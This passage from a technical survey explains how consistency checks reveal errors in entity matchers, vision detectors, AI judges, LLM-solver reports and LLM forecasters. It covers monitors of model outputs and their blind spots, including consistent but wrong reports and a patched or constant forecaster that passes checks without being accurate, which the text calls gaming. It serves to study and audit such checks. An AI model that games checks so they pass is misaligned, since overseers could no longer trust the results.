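De Meer Pardo and Braschler report an average gain of 24 points on a scale of 100, but about 90 per cent of the total gain comes from the two runs that started near zero. The results on songs and CLER's results on companies are better evidence of what the method does for a decent matcher, and there the gains were 5 or 6 points. The cleaned groups from CLER's run on companies largely passed the method's own test, but more than a fifth of the false matches survived.

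The quality of the labels mattered most where the matcher was weak. When the labels came from a language model with 7 billion parameters instead of from the answer key, CLER's final F1 on companies was still 0.90. For DistilBERT on cameras, the cleaning removed 88 per cent of the true matches. On computer screens, F1 ended at 0.31, lower than before the cleaning.

TransClean also does little for a matcher that finds too few matches. On the shop products, CLER found 0.2 per cent of the true matches and produced no false ones, so TransClean had no false matches to remove.

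### The nearest consistent grouping

TransClean chooses its cuts by a rule of thumb, but the underlying problem has an exact definition, called correlation clustering. Given a verdict of "same" or "different" on every pair, the task is to find the grouping that overturns the fewest verdicts. García-Soriano and Schohn (2026), in *Approximate Dual Separation for the Cluster LP*, count these as the "same" pairs a grouping separates plus the "different" pairs it puts together. The number of groups doesn't have to be chosen in advance.

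The smallest number of verdicts that disagree with any one grouping is the distance d(v, W) from the first section, where W is the set of all possible groupings, so at least that many verdicts are wrong.

With three records and the verdicts yes, yes, no, the distance is 1 and three groupings tie for nearest, so there's no basis for choosing among them. Larger groups provide more evidence. If one false match joins two groups of five and every other verdict is correct, keeping the groups apart overturns one verdict, while merging them overturns 24. If the matcher instead misses one match inside a group of five, keeping the group together overturns one verdict, while splitting off either of the two records overturns three. The nearest grouping is correct in both cases, but it may not be if the matcher repeats the same mistake across many pairs.

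Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. A popular shortcut is the pivot algorithm, which *Pivot based correlation clustering in the presence of good clusters* (2026) explains. The algorithm picks a record at random, groups it with all its matches, and repeats this with the remaining records. On average, the resulting groups disagree with the matcher on at most three times the minimum number of pairs. A more complicated algorithm by García-Soriano and Schohn guarantees a factor of just over 1.3865, down from a previous best of 1.485.

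An auditor can use such a guarantee to calculate a minimum number of errors. If this algorithm returns a grouping that overturns 1,000 verdicts, any consistent grouping must overturn at least about 1,000/1.3865, or 720, so at least about that many of the matcher's verdicts are wrong. The guarantee requires a verdict on every pair. When many verdicts are missing, the known guarantees get weaker as the number of records grows.

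### When enforcing the rule destroys accuracy

A program that has to sort records into groups must resolve the contradictions, and the simplest way is to accept every implied match. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong, using three records named "Sakura Sushi". One has a Portland address, one has a Seattle address, and one has only the name. The name-only record conflicts with neither of the others, so the matcher links it to both, with scores of 0.91 and 0.88. The matcher never compares the Portland and Seattle records directly, but the program accepts the implied match between them and merges two restaurants in different cities.

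Pavani and colleagues compared three ways of grouping records on six public datasets. The baseline attaches records to a central record and does not follow chains of matches. The second method accepts every implied match. The third, verified merge, first groups each record with its best match. When the matcher has linked records from two of these groups, verified merge takes up to three typical records from each and has the matcher compare them across the groups. If the matcher rejects any pair, the groups stay separate.

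| Dataset | Baseline F1 | Accept all implied matches | Verified merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cora (citations) | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Geographic settlements | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| DBLP–Scholar (publications) | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| MusicBrainz 200K (songs) | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV (5 million records) | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Accepting all implied matches helped a lot on Cora, where nearly all the direct matches were correct. On NCV it reduced F1 from 0.667 to 0.002, because one false link between two groups of 1,000 records creates a million false matches. DistilBERT's company matches had failed in the same way, with an F1 of 0.82 on the pairs it judged and almost zero once the implied matches were included.

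A matcher can be highly accurate on pairs and still produce matches that do not chain together. The best matcher on NCV had scored 0.993 on held-out pairs. Hora de Carvalho and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy for groups as well as for pairs.

Verified merge clearly beat both alternatives on the geographic data, but on NCV it only equalled the baseline, and on MusicBrainz it did much worse. About half of the baseline's matches on MusicBrainz were false, so the matcher was too unreliable to verify its own mergers. Pavani and colleagues ran each method only once, so the small difference on Cora may be due to chance.

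The merged groups on NCV are transitive, although nearly all the matches in them are false. An auditor who receives only these groups will therefore find no violations, even though they are the worst output in the table. The contradictions exist only in the matcher's separate verdicts on pairs, so the auditor has to request the verdicts as they were before any program repaired them.

A program can also enforce consistency by deleting matches. Wu, Chu and colleagues (2022) tested this on eleven datasets in *Ground Truth Inference for Weakly Supervised Entity Matching*. The average F1 was 0.805 when they ignored transitivity and 0.701 when they repaired the violations afterwards. Their own method, which accounts for transitivity while estimating the matches, reached 0.861.

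Part of the damage came from the repair's false assumption that, in datasets made of two lists, neither list contained duplicates. This meant each record could keep only one match. One dataset links 2,616 papers in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, to entries in Google Scholar, and its answer key has 5,347 matches. The repair could keep at most 2,616 of them, which limits F1 to about 0.66 even if every match it keeps is correct. The repair scored 0.625, compared with 0.911 for the method that built the rule in.

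The earlier program, ZeroER, requires the probability that B matches C to be at least the probability that A matches B times the probability that A matches C. This rule assumes that the two matches with A are independent. If their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, ZeroER requires a probability of at least 0.42 for B and C. But both matches could hold together in as little as 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3 of cases, so a probability of 0.35 for B and C is possible, and ZeroER would change it unnecessarily.

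Rounding match probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.35 to yes or no gives yes, yes, no. This violates transitivity, but the probabilities may still be sound, so violations among rounded verdicts don't prove miscalibration.

### Answer keys that contradict themselves

The answer keys that researchers use to score matchers can violate transitivity too. Wu, Chu and their colleagues inspected 30 public datasets. In those made of two lists, the key doesn't label pairs within a list, so they looked for contradictions among groups of four records. If A and B come from one list and X and Y from the other, and the key matches A with X, B with X and A with Y, then B must also match Y, and a key that labels B and Y as different is inconsistent.

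Wu and colleagues found violations in 6 of the 30 keys, and about 4 per cent of the labelled pairs in those six were involved in one. They then examined a random sample by hand. The key contained a false match in 40 per cent of cases and had left out a true one in 60 per cent, so a matcher that correctly finds an omitted match is marked wrong.

Those percentages cover only the errors that break the rule. A false match between two records with no other matches would not break it, so false matches may make up more than 40 per cent of all the errors in the keys. Passing the test is also weak evidence that some of the other 24 keys are correct. The key for the Fodor's and Zagat restaurants has 112 matches, and no record appears in more than one of them, so it would pass however many were wrong.

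## Runtime checks on vision systems and AI judges

A check on a self-driving car's vision system has to run as the outputs arrive, because the car acts on each camera frame within a fraction of a second. The check can use only the latest output and the ones just before it, whereas an auditor of linked records can usually wait until the whole file is ready.

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) generalized such checks in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. Programmers have long written assertions, lines of code that raise an alarm when a condition that should always hold is violated, for example when a customer's age is negative. A model assertion checks the outputs of a machine learning model in the same way.

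### How to write an assertion

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and gives it a label, such as "car" or "pedestrian". A model assertion is a short function that takes the detector's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where zero means no problem detected and higher numbers mean more severe problems. On a car with a camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), the function can project each object the lidar model detected onto the camera image and count those that don't overlap any object the camera model detected.

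Rules about time also need a way to recognise the same object in successive frames. The developer supplies a function that gives each object an identifier, another that lists the attributes that should stay the same, and a time limit, T. The software checks that each object keeps its attributes and appears or disappears at most once within T seconds. For example, a car that drives into view passes, but one that vanishes for a frame and comes back breaks the rule because it has both disappeared and reappeared.

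The same code works for heart monitors. Cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. With T set to 30 seconds, the alarm goes off if a classifier switches to "fibrillation" and back within that time. Each assertion in the study took at most 60 lines of code.

Many of these constraints are soft. For example, a detector is right to stop reporting a car while a passing van hides it. The flicker rule also needs frames that are close together in time, so Kang and colleagues did not use it on a driving dataset with only two frames per second.

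### How often the alarms were right

To measure precision, the researchers drew 50 random alarms from each assertion and checked by hand whether the model had made an error.

| Assertion | What triggers it | Alarms with a model error |
|---|---|---|
| News | A face changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 100% |
| Heart rhythm | The diagnosis switches and switches back within 30 seconds | 100% |
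| Flicker | An object vanishes and returns | 96% |
| Appear | An object shows up only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | The lidar and camera models disagree | 98% |

In the remaining flicker and appear alarms, the detector was right and the function that assigns identifiers made the mistake. An alarm from a rule about time can therefore come from an error in either the detector or the tracking. The precision figures are high but come from small samples. A rule with a true precision of about 94 per cent could still produce 50 correct alarms out of 50. The news footage also came from segments already known to be problematic.

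The assertions also found errors that the detector had made with high confidence. A common alternative, reviewing the outputs with the lowest confidence, misses such errors. In traffic video, some of the errors the assertions caught had higher confidence than 94 per cent of all the detector's boxes. A car missed during flicker has no box and therefore no confidence score, so the researchers used the average confidence of the boxes before and after the gap.

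Precision does not measure how many errors a check misses. Kang and colleagues measured this only once, on labels made by people. They bought labels from Scale AI, a labelling company, for 1,000 random frames of the traffic video and checked all 469 boxes by hand. The labels contained 32 wrong classes, and an assertion that each object must keep the same label caught four of them. The assertion misses an error if a labeller repeats it in every frame, for example by always calling the same van a car.

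### Retraining on violations

A broken assertion can also suggest a correction. If a detector labels an object "car" in nine frames and "truck" in one, the software changes the odd one to "car". If a car vanishes for a frame, the software can fill in a box using the car's position in the neighbouring frames. Kang and colleagues retrained a detector on 1,000 frames of traffic video, 750 of which had broken the flicker rule. Its score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100, without new human labels. For self-driving cars, where the corrections came from the lidar model, the score rose from 10.6 to 14.1. The heart classifier's accuracy rose only from 70.7 to 72.1 per cent.

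They also used assertions to choose which frames to send to human labellers. After each round, they favoured the assertions whose violations had fallen most, assuming that fewer violations mean a more accurate detector. On the traffic video, this method reached a target accuracy with 40 per cent fewer labels than choosing frames at random or by low confidence.

That assumption held in these tests, which measured accuracy separately on another day's video. It may not hold in general, because a detector trained on smoothed boxes could learn to report a false car consistently across frames. Developers who retrain on an assertion's corrections therefore need a check kept out of training to tell whether the detector has improved.

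### Later checks on vision systems

Hand-written assertions require someone to anticipate each type of error. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) replaces much of this work with statistics. The developer chooses quantities, such as a vehicle's speed or the volume of its bounding box, and the software learns from existing labels how likely each value is. It scores each object by averaging the logarithms of these likelihoods. To find vehicles that human labellers missed, the software ranks the objects that only the detector found, with the most realistic first.

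On driving data from Lyft, 69 per cent of the software's top ten suggestions were real omissions, compared with 32 to 39 per cent for a hand-written assertion from 2020. The gap was smaller on the researchers' own data, where the software scored 76 per cent and the assertion 49 to 71 per cent. In one 15-second scene that the researchers audited completely, the software found 18 of the 24 missing objects. In another scene, it found a motorcycle that both the labelling company and an internal audit had missed. The motorcycle was in view for less than a second, so a rule that real objects stay in view for at least a second would have wrongly flagged a correct detection of it.

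The learned checks also found errors in the detector itself that the 2020 assertions could not. With everything the flicker, appear and multibox rules had caught excluded, 82 per cent of the alarms were correct, counting the top ten from each of five scenes. One correct alarm was for a false track that did not flicker, because its boxes overlapped from frame to frame, but the way they overlapped was unlikely.

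Other researchers have taken their rules from elsewhere. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes one monitor that turns clauses of the highway code into logical assertions and another for objects that move in regular cycles, as on a production line. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes rules about the order of events, such as that a robot must not drop an object before reaching the deposit box. The monitor checks these rules using embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image, without calculating the exact position of every object.

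Some monitors use the detector's internal activity instead of its outputs. *TRIM* (2026) tests one that uses several frames to catch errors in three-dimensional object detection. When set to catch 80 per cent of errors, the monitor had a false alarm rate of 50 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for a matching single-frame version. Catching 95 per cent of errors raised the rate to 76 per cent. Using several frames therefore helps a little, but false alarms are still too frequent for a car to brake at every alarm.

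Large models that interpret both images and text can check rules that are hard to write as code. *PhysTrace* (2026) uses one to check AI-generated video for objects that disappear behind others and never return, or that pass through solid obstacles. The model describes what should happen next, and the software compares this with what the video shows. But the model may be poor at following events. In *What's the Catch?* (2026), people correctly judged whether a sequence of frames was out of order 83.8 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model of this type, was right 51.5 per cent of the time on the same sequences, which is about chance.

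### Errors that never change

Most of these checks look for outputs that change when they shouldn't, so they can miss an error that stays the same. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) worked out exactly what such errors are for models that read charts. A common test redraws a chart in new colours and fonts and checks that the model's answer stays the same. If the model reads every bar 10 per cent too high, it reads a bar of 50 as 55 in every style and passes.

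Their alternative is to change the data so that the right answer must change in a known way. Suppose the auditor doubles every value. The bar is now 100 and the model reads 110, which is twice its earlier answer, so the error is still hidden. If the auditor instead adds 100 to every value, the bar is 150 and the model reads 165. Its earlier answer plus 100 is 155, so the two answers are inconsistent. The auditor can detect this without knowing the true value.

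In general, an edit fails to expose an error when the order of the edit and the misreading doesn't affect the result. Suppose the model reads a true value a as αa + β. Doubling the data produces a mismatch of size β, and adding δ produces a mismatch of δ(α − 1). Both are zero only if β = 0 and α = 1, meaning the model reads correctly. The two edits together therefore expose every error of this form, while either one alone misses some.

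The proof assumes that the auditor flags any mismatch, but in practice Khanbayov and Kurban allowed a difference of 5 per cent. If the auditor had added 5 instead of 100, the mismatch would have been half a point on an expected answer of 60, and the auditor would not have flagged it.

The researchers tested the method on 97 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had kept giving when they restyled the charts. It flagged 54 per cent of them, but also flagged 14 per cent of correct answers. In a sample of 200 errors that the researchers sorted by hand, it detected 92 per cent of those in which the model misread a number and 30 per cent of those in which it confused labels. Label errors were harder to detect partly because the researchers tested labels by swapping two of them. A model that always mistakes A for B and B for A makes the same mistake after the swap, so its answers remain consistent.

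### An impossible count of verdicts

An AI judge's verdicts can be checked as they arrive too, and the simplest check is to count them. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied how often small language models drop a correct answer when the user objects. They needed a judge because simply searching for the right answer in the text fails on replies such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which mention the right answer while abandoning it. Their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave each reply one of four verdicts, and the first run on 200 conversations produced these totals:

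| Verdict | Count |
|---|---|
| CORRECT | 190 |
| INCORRECT | 0 |
| RETRACTED | 10 |
| UNCLEAR | 0 |

A count of zero for INCORRECT is possible in itself, but it conflicted with conversations the researchers had read, in which the model settled on the wrong answer, "Venus". The results also implied that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters had answered every trivia question correctly before the user objected.

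The error came from the program that read the judge's verdicts, not from the judge. The program searched for the word CORRECT first, and because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, it recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The researchers fixed it by matching whole words and searching for INCORRECT first. They had saved the conversations, so they only had to grade them again, which took minutes.

Aamir and Bin Adil recommend checking a judge's totals for impossible values before trusting any of its labels. This catches a fault that removes a whole category, but it can easily miss a smaller one. If the program had misread only half of the INCORRECT verdicts, the count would not have been zero and might have looked reasonable. An auditor can make the check stricter by planting answers known to be wrong. If the batch contained 20 of them, fewer than 20 INCORRECT verdicts would prove that something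 had failed, although correct answers wrongly marked INCORRECT could still bring the count up to 20 and hide the failure.

### When a judge contradicts its own reason

Many judges give a reason with each verdict, so a single case can be checked by comparing the two. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) used four small language models to judge whether chatbot replies complied with rules such as the EU's AI Act. Sometimes a judge wrote that a reply "does not signal its limitations" but still marked it compliant.

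Dussert's program counted a contradiction if the verdict was "compliant" and the reason contained "does not", "fails", "missing", "no", "without" or "lacks". The table gives the results for 864 entries per judge. The contradiction rates also include entries where the score or reason was missing. The last column comes from a separate set of 49 cases with known answers, each with four yes-or-no questions.

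| Judge | Contradicted | Reason supports verdict | Unclear | Right on known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 4.5% | 91.6% | 3.9% | 69.1% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 2.5% | 92.6% | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| gemma3:4b | 6.5% | 69.1% | 24.4% | 66.3% |
| mistral:7b | 3.6% | 92.7% | 3.7% | 51.5% |

The word search wrongly counts praise such as "no unexplained acronyms" as a contradiction because it contains "no". On questions about transparency, a filter for such phrases reduced phi4-mini's false alarms from 21.2 to 13.8 per cent. The search can also miss real contradictions, because a reason such as "The reply claims to come from a doctor" can describe a violation without any negative word. It does not check for the opposite contradiction, in which the reason is favourable but the verdict is "violation".

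Other researchers use a language model to compare the verdict with the reason. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had a model label each verdict and its reason as consistent, contradictory or unclear. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, used a model to infer a verdict from the reason alone, then compared it with the judge's actual verdict. Either method should handle "no unexplained acronyms" better, but the auditor then depends on a second model that can also be wrong.

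Asking a judge for reasons can also change its verdicts. Jin and Chen found that code reviewers rejected correct programs more often when they had to explain their decisions and propose fixes. An auditor who asks for reasons only to check them may therefore make the judge less accurate.

mistral:7b gave reasons that supported its verdicts more often than any other judge, but it was also the least accurate and did little better than chance on the known cases. gemma3:4b was far less consistent but was right more often. With so few cases, the order of the middle two judges could easily change, but there is no sign that consistent judges are more accurate. Mikhailov and colleagues found the same problem in a larger study of twelve judges and 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The judges often disagreed with people about which response was better and still gave reasons that supported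 their own choice.

### Why a consistent report can be wrong

Huang and Deng (2026) proved in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that checks of this type have a limit that improving the comparison cannot remove. They studied systems in which a solver, a program that decides logical questions with certainty, finds the answer and a language model reports it to the user.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether any input can crash a program. The solver searches for such an input and proves that none exists, so the program is safe. The language model's report repeats the solver's verdict and draws a conclusion from it, and it can get either part wrong. An auditor could run three different checks on the report:

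| Report | Conclusion against true verdict | Repeated verdict against true verdict | Repeated verdict against conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No such input, so it is safe" | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| "No such input, but it is unsafe" | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| "There is such an input, so it is unsafe" | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

Only the check in the second column rejects both wrong conclusions. An auditor who doesn't have the solver's verdict can run only the check in the last column, which accepts the report that is wrong in both parts.

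The proof uses two programs. The first is safe and the second can crash, but the model outputs the same report for both: "There is such an input, so it is unsafe." A check that reads only the report receives identical text in both cases, so it must either accept both reports or reject both. Rejecting both raises a false alarm about the second program, so a check that never rejects a correct report must also accept the wrong report about the first.

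The same reasoning applies to a check that reads only the repeated verdict, because the conclusion may be wrong even when the verdict is right. Comparing the conclusion with the true verdict avoids both problems, because the true verdict determines what the conclusion should be. This works only if the solver is correct and was given the right question.

On a yes-or-no question, a report whose verdict and conclusion are both wrong is always consistent, because each can be wrong in only one way. When there are more possible answers, the two errors can conflict, so the check would catch some of these reports, but it would still accept those in which the errors match.

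Huang and Deng tested five language models on material that contained misleading text, and the models gave the wrong conclusion in 295 of 480 reports. In 43 per cent of the wrong reports, the repeated verdict was wrong too, so a consistency check would have accepted them. Warning the models about misleading text reduced the wrong conclusions to 68, but 47 per cent of those were still consistent.

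Huang and Deng point out that a program able to run the complete check can work out the right conclusion itself and show that to the user instead of the model's. An AI judge usually has no solver that can work out the right verdict, and its reason and verdict come from the same model, so a single misunderstanding can make both wrong in the same way.

For some tasks, an auditor can get outside evidence on individual cases. When a code reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, Jin and Chen's method runs the original and fixed versions on tests. If the original passes, the rejection was probably a mistake, even if the reviewer's reason supported it well. The tests may be incomplete, but they do not depend on the reviewer's account of the code.

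## Forecasting models tested on logically related questions

An auditor can run tests on a rejected program immediately, but can't check a forecast about 2035 against the outcome until then. The auditor can already check whether the forecast is logically consistent with other forecasts. If a model gives a 30 per cent chance of people landing on Mars by 2030 and a 20 per cent chance of their landing by 2035, at least one figure is wrong, because any landing by 2030 is also a landing by 2035.

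Even a known outcome is weak evidence about a single forecast. Events with a 20 per cent chance happen one time in five, so one such event doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Measuring accuracy takes many questions with known outcomes, but two answers can be enough to reveal a contradiction.

Researchers can ask a model about past events instead, but its training data may include the outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues add in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) that a new kind of question may have no suitable past cases, as was true before 2020 of questions about pandemics.

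### From chess positions to forecasts

Besides rotating chess positions, Fluri and colleagues tested positions in which a player has only one legal move. Making that move can't change who should win, so a program should rate the position the same before and after. Leela Chess Zero's rating shifted by more than 0.05 in 6.3 per cent of 400,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01 per cent.

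Researchers asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to forecast events, such as whether women would hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, then asked separately for the probability that each event would not happen. The two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. GPT-4's answers missed this total by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9 per cent of 175 pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo's did so in 52.6 per cent.

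They also tested Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, to equal the probability of B given A, times the probability of A. Both products are the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4 broke this rule in 58.8 per cent of cases. This figure isn't comparable with the 10.9 per cent, because a gap of only 0.04 between the products counted as a strong violation.

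Some of the contradictions were due to chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. To measure this, Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times. Chance explained less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found with reworded questions.

### Building sets of related questions

Paleka and colleagues turned these tests into a larger benchmark with a common scale. They used questions about events in mid-2024, so the researchers could look up the answers, but the answers were not in the models' training data, which ended earlier. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write another 1,000 from news articles. Articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to nearly all questions based on them would have been "yes". To get similar questions with other answers, the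 researchers had a model swap key details, such as names.

GPT-4o then wrote the related questions. For example, one was whether the United States would pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and another was whether Canada would adopt a national AI policy by then. GPT-4o combined them into a third question, whether both would happen.

Combining questions at random produces odd ones, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows by 40 per cent. To avoid these, the researchers had a model rate how relevant the questions in 2,000 possible combinations were to each other, and kept the top 200 for each check. Another model call rejected sets without the intended relation, for instance if the detailed conditions of the second question were not the opposite of the first's. Because a model did the screening, some faulty sets may have remained,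 and these could make a sound forecaster look inconsistent.

The forecaster answered every question in a separate query, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The table shows six of the ten checks, with f(A) standing for the forecaster's probability for A. The last column gives the share of news-based question sets failed by o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | o1-mini failures |
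|---|---|---|
| Negation | f(A) + f(not A) = 1 | 52% |
| Paraphrase | f(A) = f(A reworded) | 53% |
| Consequence | f(A) ≤ f(B), if A implies B | 18% |
| And | f(A) + f(B) − 1 ≤ f(A and B) ≤ the smaller of f(A) and f(B) | 23% |
| Conditional | f(A) × f(B given A) = f(A and B) | 66% |
| Expected evidence | f(A) = f(A given B) × f(B) + f(A given not B) × (1 − f(B)) | 45% |

Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 50 per cent chance of winning an election, and a 40 per cent chance of cutting taxes if it wins. Under the conditional rule, the chance that it wins and cuts taxes must be 20 per cent. Under the expected evidence rule, the chance of A must equal the average of its chances with and without B, weighted by how likely B is to happen or not. The consequence and "and" rules allow a range of answers rather than one value, which probably explains why o1-mini broke them less often.

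### Measuring a contradiction by the profit from it

To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices for bets. Their arbitrage metric measures a violation by the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting at those prices.

The bets go through an imaginary market maker that changes its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from f to p earns log(p/f) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. One of these is a loss, so a trader can't guarantee a profit from a single forecast.

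Now suppose the forecaster gives A a probability of 0.5 and "not A" a probability of 0.6. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, which makes them consistent. The total profit is

log(p/0.5) + log(p/0.4) = log(p²/0.20) if A happens, and

log((1 − p)/0.5) + log((1 − p)/0.6) = log((1 − p)²/0.30) if it doesn't.

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the best guarantee is where they are equal. This happens at p ≈ 0.449, where both are about 0.01. The same steps give a general formula for negation:

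violation = −2 log(√(f(A) × (1 − f(not A))) + √((1 − f(A)) × f(not A))).

If the forecasts add up to 1, the expression inside the logarithm is 1 and the violation is zero. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 give a violation of only 0.0001.

Paleka and colleagues count a set as failed when the violation reaches about 0.01, as it does when two probabilities that should total 1 are 0.5 and 0.6. Any total other than 1 proves an error, but a model may give a candidate 48 per cent on one run and 50 per cent on the next, and they didn't want to fail a forecaster for that. This tolerance also lets small, systematic errors pass.

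The metric penalises contradictions more heavily near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 for A and 0.01 for "not A" also miss the correct total of 1 by 0.1, but the violation is about 0.057, more than five times as large. The first forecast implies an 11 per cent chance of "not A", while the second gives it 1 per cent, which is a large difference to someone betting at long odds.

Every check uses the same unit, so the researchers can average violations across checks. They also used a second measure, the frequentist metric, which compares each gap with the random error expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by running simulations. Others have extended the betting approach to larger sets of forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to 14 related questions at a time.

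### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a constant forecast can score well with little skill when most outcomes are the same. If one event in ten happens, always answering 10 per cent scores 0.09.

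Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, most of them both with and without instructions to reason before answering. They left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25. For each check, they then calculated the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. These are the results for the arbitrage metric:

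| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was the best predictor of forecasters' accuracy on the forecasting sites' questions and among the best on the news questions. The negation check was also useful on the forecasting sites' questions, but on the news questions, forecasters that passed it more often tended to be slightly less accurate.

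These figures come from only 14 forecasters on the first set of questions and 12 on the second. If the 12 forecasters were independent, a correlation of −0.36 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.77 to 0.27, so there may be no relation. But several forecasters used versions of the same model, so they were not independent. The 0.92 is also the highest of 40 correlations (ten checks, two sets of questions and two metrics), so it probably overstates the conditional check's true correlation. Even so, the check's correlation was at least 0.69 on both sets with both metrics, which would be surprising by chance alone.

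A more serious doubt is whether consistency measures anything specific to forecasting, since better models may be better at everything, including logic and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation. To see how much, they compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam.

| Compared with Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
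|---|---|---|
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| All ten checks, arbitrage metric | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| All ten checks, frequentist metric | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Consistency predicted forecasting accuracy better than MMLU scores did in every comparison, though the advantage was small enough to be chance with the arbitrage metric and larger with the frequentist metric. The MMLU scores also only approximately matched the forecasters tested. These results make it less likely that general ability fully explains the link between consistency and accuracy, but they don't rule it out. A stronger test would check whether more consistent forecasters are still more accurate when their MMLU scores are equal.

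### Patching a forecaster to pass

If consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that takes a question, writes related questions, and asks an ordinary model for a forecast on each. It then works out the prices that the trader would choose and returns the price for the original question. In the earlier example, it would answer 0.449 instead of 0.5.

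Applying ArbitrageForecaster once doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose the model assigns a question a probability of 0.5, a rewording of it 0.6, and a rewording of the rewording 0.7. ArbitrageForecaster answers the original question by combining the first two forecasts, which gives about 0.55. It answers the reworded question by combining the second and third, which gives about 0.65. The two answers are still about 0.1 apart.

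Applying the program to its own output can bring them closer, but the cost rises steeply with each round. With all ten checks, one round takes 49 model calls per question and four rounds take nearly six million. Four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o mini. The researchers therefore patched GPT-4o mini on only a few checks. The table shows its results on the news questions after four rounds.

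| | Unpatched | Patched on negation | Patched on paraphrase | Patched on both | Patched on expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
| Fails paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
| Fails "and" | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| Fails conditional | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Average violation, all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
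| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

The negation patch worked very well on the negation check, but it more than tripled the failures on the "and" check and made the forecasts less accurate. The paraphrase and expected evidence patches slightly improved the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues concluded that patching a forecaster on one check doesn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks.

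Patching one inconsistency can create another. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to A, 0.6 to B given A, and 0.3 to "A and B". These satisfy the conditional rule, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. But the model also assigns 0.4 to "not both", which implies 0.6 for "A and B". The negation patch resolves this conflict by moving "A and B" from 0.3 to about 0.445. The answers to the question and its opposite now agree, but the new value breaks the conditional rule. If 0.3 was the right answer, the patch also made the forecast less accurate.

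A developer who reported only the negation results could present this as a large improvement. An auditor would catch this form of gaming with a check that the patch did not use, such as the conditional rule.

### Answering 50 per cent to everything

A forecaster can also pass many checks without using any information about the world. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. It gives an event and its opposite 50 per cent each, and its answer stays the same when someone rewords a question. It passes seven of the ten checks in total.

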